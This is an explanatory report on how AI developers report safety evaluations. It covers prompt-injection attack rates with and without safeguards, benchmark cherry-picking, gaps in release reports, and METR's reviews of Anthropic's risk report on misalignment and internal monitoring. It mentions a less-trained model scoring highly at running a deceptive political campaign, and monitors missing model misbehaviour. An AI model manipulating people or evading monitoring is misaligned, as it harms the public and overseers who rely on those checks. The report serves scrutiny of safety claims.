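The rate with safeguards is more useful for predicting how the product will behave in ordinary use. The rate without them matters if attackers get around the safeguards, if someone steals the model, or if another company builds a product on it without safeguards. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should publish both rates, because either one alone can mislead.

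In some cases the two kinds of result are almost opposites. In the manipulation test whose result Anthropic called inconclusive, the task was to run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. A version of Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse harmful requests got median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part. It would be accurate to report either that the model won't run such campaigns or that it has nearly all the skills the test can measure.

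Safeguards can change which model is being tested. When one of Fable 5.1's filters flags a possible cyberattack, the system passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Shade's older coding test, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled, but in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

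So the 9.26% reported for Fable 5.1 almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. A developer could truthfully claim that no attack had worked on Fable 5.1 itself, but users get the combination, so this should not reassure them much. It would also be weak evidence about Fable 5.1, because the filter had let those 369 requests through, and they may have contained attacks that were easier to resist.

### The rest of the test setup

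A developer also controls the tools, time and prompt that a model gets. In a test for a dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon, giving the model fewer tools, less time or a plain prompt tends to lower its score and make it look safer. An outsider may find this hard to notice, since a low score looks the same whether the model couldn't do the task or didn't get a proper chance.

The layout of a prompt can change test results. Ulurmak and Kurban's (2026) survey of 373 studies, *EvalSafetyGap*, describes experiments in which reformatting the prompt changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 56 percentage points, though the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the experiments tested ability, not safety, so Ulurmak and Kurban treat an effect on safety tests as a possibility for researchers to check.

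Ulurmak and Kurban list what a safety test has to specify before anyone can interpret its score:

- which behaviour counts as harmful
- what the attacker can see and do
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when the test stops
- how the judge scores refusals and partial answers
- how often the model refuses harmless requests
- the exact version of the model, with its instructions, settings and tools

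If a report leaves out any of these, two attack success rates that look comparable may measure different things. VentureBeat gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which covers prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to other services. OpenAI reports the result as a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic reports attack success rates for several kinds of task. Subtracting one company's figures from 100 doesn't make them comparable to the other's, because the attacks differ too.

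Test settings can change how safe a system looks without anyone intending it. Gray Swan discovered that some of its runs for earlier Claude system cards were labeled "without thinking" even though the models had been able to reason before answering. Anthropic disclosed the error and used corrected settings in the Fable 5.1 card. The setting can matter a lot. Shade's stronger version succeeded in 19.47% of its attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking and 40.30% without. For Opus 5, it succeeded more often with thinking (90.93%) than without (84.94%), so neither setting makes every model look safer.

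### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

Two measures can disagree even when they use exactly the same results. In the dispute over COMPAS, the tool for assessing defendants, ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite conclusions by measuring fairness differently. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that simple algebra connects the measures. For any group of people:

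FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high-risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 30% in each of two groups of 2,000 people. Half of group A reoffends, but only a fifth of group B does. The results would be as follows.

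| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Others flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Flags that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Reoffenders missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The maker of the tool can correctly say that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups and that the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. A critic can correctly reply that a person who wouldn't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To bring group A's false-positive rate down to 4.4% while keeping the PPV at 80%, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of group A's reoffenders. As long as the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, it can't equalise the PPV, the false-positive rate and the share of reoffenders missed all at once.

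The same arithmetic applies to the filters that AI developers use to block harmful requests. Take a filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the requests in a test are harmful, 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, as might be true among ordinary users, only 8% of the requests it blocks will be harmful. A developer can therefore make the same filter look precise or imprecise by choosing the mix of requests in the test.

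### When a better score just means a more capable model

Safetywashing relies on safety scores that go up simply because models get more capable. Ren and colleagues looked for such scores by combining models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score and checking how closely safety benchmark scores followed it. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

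How researchers measure a property can matter as much as which property they choose. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right, so it tends to improve as models become more capable. Calibration error measures only whether confidence matches accuracy, and Ren and colleagues found that it was much less closely related to capability.

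Ren and colleagues' study dates from 2024, and its models are now far behind the best ones. More capable models do worse on some newer tests. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, yet the stronger version of Shade succeeded against it almost three times as often as against Sonnet 5, with thinking on and probes off. Most of what Ren and colleagues warned about can still happen, though, because developers still choose their benchmarks. A developer that wants to show rising safety scores can pick only tests on which scores rise with capability. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, resistance to attack and openness about governance separately instead of merging them into one safety score.

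### Picking the luckiest result

The differences so far have causes, such as a stronger attacker or a different mix of requests, but a developer can also benefit from results that differ only by luck.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and each test draws a fresh sample of 100 requests. Some samples will be easier than others by chance, so the scores will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. As with bond ratings, the best of several scores will on average be too high. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. A developer that reports only its best score would therefore report about 86% after ten tests, or 87% after 20, instead of 80%.

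Tests often share some of their errors, as when they all use the same lenient judge. A shared error raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't add to the gain from picking the best one. If every pair of results has correlation r, that gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). The table shows the average gain in this example, in percentage points.

| Results to choose from | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
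|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

Having ten results to choose from instead of one helps a developer much more than having 20 instead of ten. These gains are small compared with those from changing the attacker or turning off the safeguards, but companies compete over a few points. The same arithmetic applies when a developer privately tries many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes the best.

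Luck can mislead readers more when a test has a pass mark. An inadequate system with a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing them all. It therefore has a 65% chance of passing at least one, which the developer can then cite. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one pass falls to about 40%. If the tests always agree, it falls to 10%. Readers can correct for this, as statisticians do with p-values, only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

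The same numbers can also work against an honest developer. A good system that has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will fail at least one 65% of the time. If its developer publishes everything, readers will usually see a failure, which may well be a fluke. So a developer who sets aside one bad result out of ten isn't necessarily misleading itself or anyone else. But the developer of the inadequate system can give the same explanation for its nine failures.

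### Winning by choosing the datasets

Researchers have shown with real data how much the selection of tests can change results, though mostly in fields unrelated to safety. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) contains a clear example. The paper describes a collection of datasets for testing methods that classify time series, which are measurements taken over time, such as heartbeats. It includes a mock research report on a new method called FQT, which beat a standard method on all 20 datasets in the report and cut the error rate on one of them from 14.8% to 8.0%.

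Every number in the mock report was real, but FQT was just the standard method with the first quarter of every time series thrown away. There was no reason to expect this to help, and on the whole it didn't. Counting a win as a cut in the error rate of at least one percentage point, FQT won on 19 of the 85 datasets in the full archive and drew or lost on the other 66. One of the 20 showcase results fell just short of a win. FQT also tended to lose by more than it won, and on a dataset of medical images its accuracy fell by 23 points.

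Dau and colleagues invented the report because they kept seeing papers that used only part of the archive without explaining why. They don't accuse anyone of cheating, and they accept that there can be good reasons to use fewer datasets. One team, for example, explained that it had picked 17 small ones because its method was slow. Without such an explanation, Dau and colleagues write, it is "essentially impossible" for an outsider to know whether the choice was fair. For some years, researchers could use the archive only if they informally promised to test on every dataset. Some broke the promise, and Dau and colleagues suspect that a few of them avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice.

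FQT was an extreme case, built to make a point. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods that people use. It ran them on 13 datasets and checked how each method ranked on every possible selection of those datasets. Researchers in the field typically report results on three to six datasets. By choosing four datasets to suit the method, someone could make any of six methods (46%) look like the best, and 77% of the methods look like one of the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to about 54% and 92%.

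Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still rank in the top three if the six datasets were chosen to favor each one. Some methods were easier to favor than others. Informer and TCN, two of the deep-learning methods, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A careful choice of five datasets could still make Informer look like the best method, and a careful choice of six could do the same for TCN.

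The choice of tests matters less when the tests have more in common. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced only six different winners, so about one model in nine could come first, compared with almost half of the forecasting methods. The choice mattered more further down the ranking, since the same 70 selections produced almost 60 different versions of the top three.

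Dehghani and colleagues use the word "lottery" because a good method can lose just because it doesn't suit the tasks its field has settled on. They think the problem is worse in fields with no agreed set of tasks, such as recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. Researchers in those fields can fit the tests to their method, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery". AI safety looks more like recommender systems than like SuperGLUE, since developers can choose from hundreds of benchmarks and often set the test conditions themselves.

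We can't tell from these experiments how often AI developers select tests in this way, or how much safer it makes their models look. Roque and colleagues searched every combination with all the results in hand, which gives the worst case. A developer preparing a release may have run only a few tests, and everybody may expect it to report some of those it would like to leave out. The experiments also measure how forecasting methods rank against each other, whereas a safety claim is usually that a model is safe enough, and even the safest model in a comparison may not be. If a developer skips the only test for a serious danger, the harm has little to do with how its model ranks on the other tests.

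Still, something similar can happen with safety tests. Anthropic published prompt-injection results for four of its models with thinking on: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Three of the four can look like the most resistant, depending on which result is chosen. Sonnet 5 has the best result on coding against the older version of Shade, and on web browsing without safeguards. Fable 5.1 has the best result on operating a computer, where only 0.07% of attacks succeeded. Opus 5 leads on that same computer test if breached scenarios are counted instead of successful attempts, with one of 14 scenarios breached by Shade, compared with two for Fable 5.1. That lead is very thin, and Anthropic attributes the difference between the two models' attempt rates on this test to noise.

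## Which tests do developers report when they release a model?

Several groups of researchers have counted which tests developers report at release and how much they say about each. The counts cover different kinds of release report, which matters because a developer may leave a test out of its announcement but describe it at length in a system card published the same day.

### What announcements advertise

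Baack and colleagues looked at the 139 models that 11 developers (seven Western and four Chinese) released in 2025, and recorded every benchmark named in each model's main announcement. Of these announcements, 27 named no benchmarks. The other 112 named 231 different benchmarks in total.

Most of these benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, but the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing new models from two companies may therefore find few scores in common.

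The 63.2% figure makes developers' results seem less comparable than they are, because it is a share of benchmarks, not of scores. Suppose ten developers each cite one benchmark that all of them use and two that no one else uses. Then only one developer cites 20 of the 21 benchmarks (95%), yet a third of the published scores are comparable across all ten companies. There are also innocent reasons why many benchmarks are cited by only one developer. The releases include models for images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had had little time to adopt them.

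Developers that cite the same benchmark may disagree about what it measures. LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark, describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it a test of "Coding" and later of "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it under "text". Some of these labels are defensible, since writing code takes reasoning. But a developer with no good result on a reasoning test can present a coding score as a reasoning result, and a reader who doesn't know the benchmark won't notice.

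Developers also cite tests they made themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own model, and more than half dated from 2025. OpenAI cited ten of its own. A company may build a test because no suitable one exists, and other developers may come to rely on it, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Still, a developer that writes the questions and the scoring rule has more control over the result than one that only chooses among existing tests.

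Public criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop developers from reporting it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in announcements came after that review. The test was new in 2025 and still spreading, so this doesn't show that the criticism had no effect, but it clearly didn't prevent developers from adopting the test.

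None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias, resistance to prompt injection or any other safety problem. This is weak evidence that developers leave safety results unreported, because Baack and colleagues excluded model cards and technical documentation, where developers usually put such results. An announcement that makes no claim about safety and cites no safety test isn't selective about safety. Selective citation becomes a problem when an announcement calls a model safe but readers have to look elsewhere for any test that supports the claim.

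One of the most popular benchmarks, a set of very hard science questions called GPQA Diamond, came out of safety research. Its creators wanted to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't easily check. Developers advertise high scores as an achievement, although Baack and colleagues point out that, given that purpose, a high score suggests a model may have outgrown human oversight.

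### Ability has shared tests and safety mostly doesn't

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, compares seven well-known models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large. One table shows which of nine capability benchmarks each developer reported, and another does the same for nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", a term that covers safety, fairness, truthfulness and similar qualities.

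The capability table has ticks in 36 of its 63 cells (57%), while the responsible-AI table, which is the same size, has only 5 (8%). Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for three of those five, and four of the seven models have none. GPT-5.2 is the only model with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model gives useful answers to harmful requests when someone tries to get around its safeguards.

A developer may have tested a model even where a cell is empty. Stanford HAI stresses that developers run internal evaluations and red-teaming, but rarely disclose results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reports prompt-injection results in great detail, but none of those tests is among the nine, so they would not count as ticks.

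The tables are also selective, because someone had to choose the 18 benchmarks. The capability list includes tests that had already become the shared standard, so it was bound to be fairly full. The safety list includes BBQ, from 2021, and several tests from 2024. A developer that considers one of these out of date and uses a harder test instead gets an empty cell. Nine different safety tests might well have produced more ticks, although it would be hard to find nine that most developers report.

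This is partly because safety is harder to measure. Stanford HAI notes that a measure of fairness suited to a hiring tool may be wrong for a hospital, which makes a universal score difficult. That explanation works less well for refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). These matter in nearly every setting, but developers vary widely in whether and how they report them.

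As a result, safety claims are harder for outsiders to check than capability claims. When a company claims that its model is good at mathematics, outsiders can usually run the same test and compare the score with those of rival models, but when it claims that the model is safe, they often have only the company's own test and its choice of comparison.

### Detail about social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, tried to measure how much developers reported, which a tick in a table doesn't show. They collected 186 reports that developers had published about their own models at release and 183 later sources, mostly by third parties. They scored each one on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as toxic language), unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label data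 and moderate content.

The scores run from 0 to 3. A report gets 0 if it doesn't address a subject, 1 for a vague statement such as "our model can exhibit bias", and 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method. To get 3, it has to describe the evaluation well enough for a reader to understand it and put the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62.

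This gap is real, but the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party work by searching for each subject, with phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" plus a keyword, and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will almost certainly describe a test for bias in some detail. A release report covers everything about a model, and it gets 0 for each subject it omits. The comparison shows that someone who wants to know about a model's biases will learn more from the independent research. It doesn't show that developers test less carefully, because the scores measure how much a report explains, not how good the test was. One annotator assigned each score, with spot checks by others, and nobody calculated how often two annotators would have agreed.

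Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting had declined, especially on bias and environmental impact. The fairest way to see this is to compare successive models from the same company, so that new companies entering the sample don't affect the result. The table shows scores for Meta's models and Google's main line of models.

| Model | Release | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta OPT | May 2022 | 3 | 3 |
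| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| Google PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | March 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 1 | 0 |

Both companies said much less about bias in 2025 than they had in 2023. A lack of know-how can't explain the change at Meta, which had published three detailed evaluations of bias. The two companies differed more in their reporting on environmental impact. Meta's declined once and then recovered, while Google already reported so little that its reporting could hardly decline further.

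Across all developers, the average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The first figure comes from only four releases. Universities and non-profits report more on environmental cost than companies do, so some of the fall may come from a change in who was releasing models. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the data. That quarter had 11 releases, so it is too early to call the rise a recovery.

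These figures cover only what developers published at release. About 13% of the developers' evaluations in the dataset came out later, in one case a year and a half after the model. The later evaluations tended to be more thorough, but many people will already have chosen a model by the time they appear.

### What developers say about the gaps

Of these counts, only the one by Reuel and colleagues included interviews about why so much was missing. They spoke to ten people in the field, five of them at for-profit companies. Their reasons included both practical difficulty and plain reluctance.

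Several interviewees said good tests don't exist. A university researcher said bias depends heavily on context and that for some kinds "there are no evals". Someone who develops evaluations at a company called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming". A person at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of research staff. Another said an organisation that rents computing power may not be able to work out its energy use, because some providers won't even reveal the data centre's zip code.

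Others spoke more openly about incentives. One company employee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". These incentives also fit the finding that developers covered sensitive content better than any other subject. A chatbot that produces hate speech immediately embarrasses its developer, and interviewees said that companies understand this kind of risk to their reputation.

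These remarks are the most direct evidence about motive in any of the studies, but they are weak evidence. The researchers found interviewees through their own professional contacts and those people's contacts. They showed interviewees charts of the declining scores before asking for explanations, which could prompt them to come up with one. An employee who says that "companies" hide bad news is describing the industry rather than a particular decision. No quoted interviewee identifies a test that a named company ran but did not report.

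The interviews also suggest that companies may avoid running a test when they expect a bad result. If a company doesn't measure its environmental impact for this reason, there is no hidden figure for anyone to find. Saying nothing about its environmental record isn't selective citation, but calling its model responsible because of its toxicity scores is, since the company has then chosen its evidence according to the results it expected.

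### How often does anyone else report the same test?

A developer's choice of tests would be less worrying if someone else had published results for the same model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a large audit led by the same researcher, examined how often this happens. It combined public results from leaderboards, developers and other evaluators into one database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations.

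The audit's database contains 49,865 pairs of one model and one benchmark, such as GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported any results.

That party is often not the developer. Of the 401 models with results on MMLU-Pro, 95.5% had results only from third parties, and third parties supplied 87% of the 213 results for GPT-5. The 98.2% therefore means that when a score looks odd, there is usually no second score to check it against, whoever published it. It is not the share of scores that developers reported for their own models.

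In Reuel and colleagues' database, developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. These figures are weak evidence of what developers report when they release a model. The database draws on public leaderboards, standard testing software and contributions from volunteers, and Reuel and colleagues warn that these sources are not a complete record. The database is much more likely to include a safety benchmark that outsiders can run than a test that a company describes only in its system card.

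The second figure, that scores diverge in 51.9% of cases, is based on far less data. Checking whether two organisations agree requires scores from both for the same model, on the same part of the same benchmark, by the same metric. The database contains 181 such groups of scores. In 94 of them, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale (five points on a test marked out of 100).

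In the audit, only 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters diverged, or about 65 of roughly 900. This much lower rate is compatible with the 51.9% if most of the 900 pairs had no scores on a shared metric to compare, which seems likely because there were only 181 groups. In that case, the 51.9% is the better guide to how often scores disagree when they can be compared, but it comes from a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the public record.

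Some of the disagreements are large. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Most changes of setup would not produce a 41-point gap, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in matching names could exaggerate the differences between scores.

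Readers often cannot find out why two scores differ. Repeating a test requires at least the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one necessary detail was missing for 96.5% of the results. For 180 pairs, the database had entries from both the developer and a third party. The third parties' entries contained 16.6% of these basic details, and the developers' entries contained none. A developer may have published a setting that nobody copied into the database, so the developers' true figure could be higher than zero.

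### Tests for dangerous abilities

Few companies publish much about the gravest risks. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index and found that only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with bioterrorism or cyberattacks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked more closely at the reports of those same three companies in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. "ChemBio" refers to chemical and biological weapons. They examined OpenAI's release report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the results show roughly the best that the industry was doing at the time.

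Reed and colleagues compared the reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a report should say about a ChemBio benchmark so that an outsider can judge the result. It asks, among other things:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out
- how many questions the test has, how the answers were graded, and what a sample question looks like
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools
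- how uncertain the score is, and how human experts do on the same test
- what the developer concludes, and what result would have changed its mind

There are 28 criteria, but some are alternatives (one set applies if people grade the answers and another if a model does), so at most 23 apply to any one test. Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 at least partly, and eight of those fully, but no single report came close to that on any test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests of laboratory knowledge, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

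All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses, but they omitted different information from their reports. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its result but no score for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' score but no margin of error. Each company could have improved its report by including what a rival reported, which suggests that much of the missing information was neither secret nor hard to provide.

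A missing comparison can change how a result looks. The report for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison isn't quite fair to them.

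The format of the virology test also mattered for OpenAI. Its report used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, suggesting that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct statement. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier one had probably stopped distinguishing between the two models.

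Here OpenAI had used the version that gave the less worrying result, but there is an innocent explanation. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI stated in the report which format it had used. On another test, OpenAI replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions, which are usually harder, and explained the change clearly.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question from any of the tests, a full account of how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether they test textbook knowledge or the kind of planning a real attacker would need. Published questions might help an attacker or end up in training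 data, but Reed and colleagues reply that a single example, with sensitive parts blacked out, would give away very little.

The study has limits. All three of its authors helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, which didn't exist when the reports came out. They tried to compensate by having two people score most tests independently and sending their assessments to the companies for comment. They also left out red-teaming and trials that measure how much a model helps real people, because STREAM doesn't cover them, but a company might reasonably base its conclusion on that evidence and treat the benchmarks as background.

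A report could meet most of these criteria and still fail to justify its conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that the same three companies often did this. Their models often did well on tests for dangerous abilities, and the companies concluded that the models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining how they got from the results to that conclusion. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results show why an explanation is needed. If a model matches or beats experts on six tests and its developer still considers the danger acceptable, the reader needs to know what would prevent someone from using the model to build a weapon.

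A model that matches experts on a multiple-choice test may still be safe, because answering written questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it, and the expert score was never meant to mark the point where a model becomes dangerous. Stein-Perlman complains that the companies should have made this argument themselves. If they don't say in advance which score would worry them, they can conclude that the model is safe whatever it scores, and it hardly matters which tests they pick.

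The 2025 reports usually didn't give reasons for judgments like this, but at least one more recent report does. Anthropic explained why it called the manipulation result for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive, so readers can assess its reasons and disagree with them.

### What an empty cell can mean

Developers report test results unevenly and in ways that are hard to compare across companies, and they report less about safety than about ability. The studies support this conclusion with different samples and methods, so it doesn't depend on the weaknesses of any one study. Whatever the cause, this is a problem because customers can't reward the safer of two models without a way to compare their safety.

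A count of missing results doesn't show why they are missing. A developer that reports no score on a benchmark may never have run it, or may have run it and disliked the result. It may also have found the test broken, replaced it with a better one, published the score in a document that the researchers didn't count, or withheld the score because the details could help an attacker. All of these look the same in a table, so a developer that chose its tests at random could leave as many cells empty as one that hid every failure.

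If developers choose which scores to publish based on how good they are, the unpublished scores should be worse than the published ones, whereas they should be about as good if developers choose at random or out of habit. Checking this requires some knowledge of the unpublished scores, and none of these studies set out to collect them.

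## Do the gaps in these reports favour the developer?

Sometimes they do. Outsiders have seen evidence that developers left out of their public reports, and some of it looked worse than what the developers had published. Such cases are rare because developers seldom let outsiders see unpublished evidence, and most have a plausible innocent explanation.

### What it takes to infer a motive

In the earlier example, a model passes six of ten safety tests, but its release report shows only five tests, all passed. Readers would need all ten results, which the report doesn't give, to calculate how likely this is by chance. There are 252 ways to choose five tests out of ten, and only six consist entirely of passes, so a developer that picked at random would report five passes about 2.4% of the time.

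The 2.4% makes luck an unlikely explanation, but habit could still explain the gaps. If the team always reports its five oldest tests, and those are also the easiest, the report will look just as good even if nobody checked the scores first. Cost can have a similar effect, since the most expensive tests, such as trials with human volunteers, may also be the hardest to pass. It therefore helps to know when the developer chose its tests, and whether it reports a given test only in years when the result is good.

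People who took part in the decision can also explain it. The company employees whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed about missing results mostly described the industry in general. A first-hand account of a particular decision would be stronger evidence, especially if it embarrassed the speaker.

An outsider with access to a developer's internal records can compare the published evidence with what the developer left out. This shows whether the omissions favour the developer, but usually not why the developer made them.

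### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has probably had the closest look. In October and November 2026 it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers the company's models posed as of mid-July. METR's staff had read a private version with material that the public version omits.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

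Jurkovic and colleagues, who had read both the public and private evidence, also believed that Anthropic's monitoring of what its models do inside the company was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, so by their account the omissions made the company look safer.

Security is a good innocent explanation for leaving these examples out. An example of something the monitors missed could show an attacker how to get past them, so a company that cared only about security would withhold the same examples as one that wanted to hide its failures. But a company can usually keep the details secret and still tell readers that the withheld examples are worse than the published ones. Anthropic's public report does have a section on the monitoring's "important limitations".

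Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so Anthropic decided what they would see. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After an earlier pilot review in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

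METR's second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help to build their successors could improve faster than people can test them. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.)

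The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the affair, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

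The public sentence was true if the speed-up was 1.97, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin when the company's own estimate was very close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

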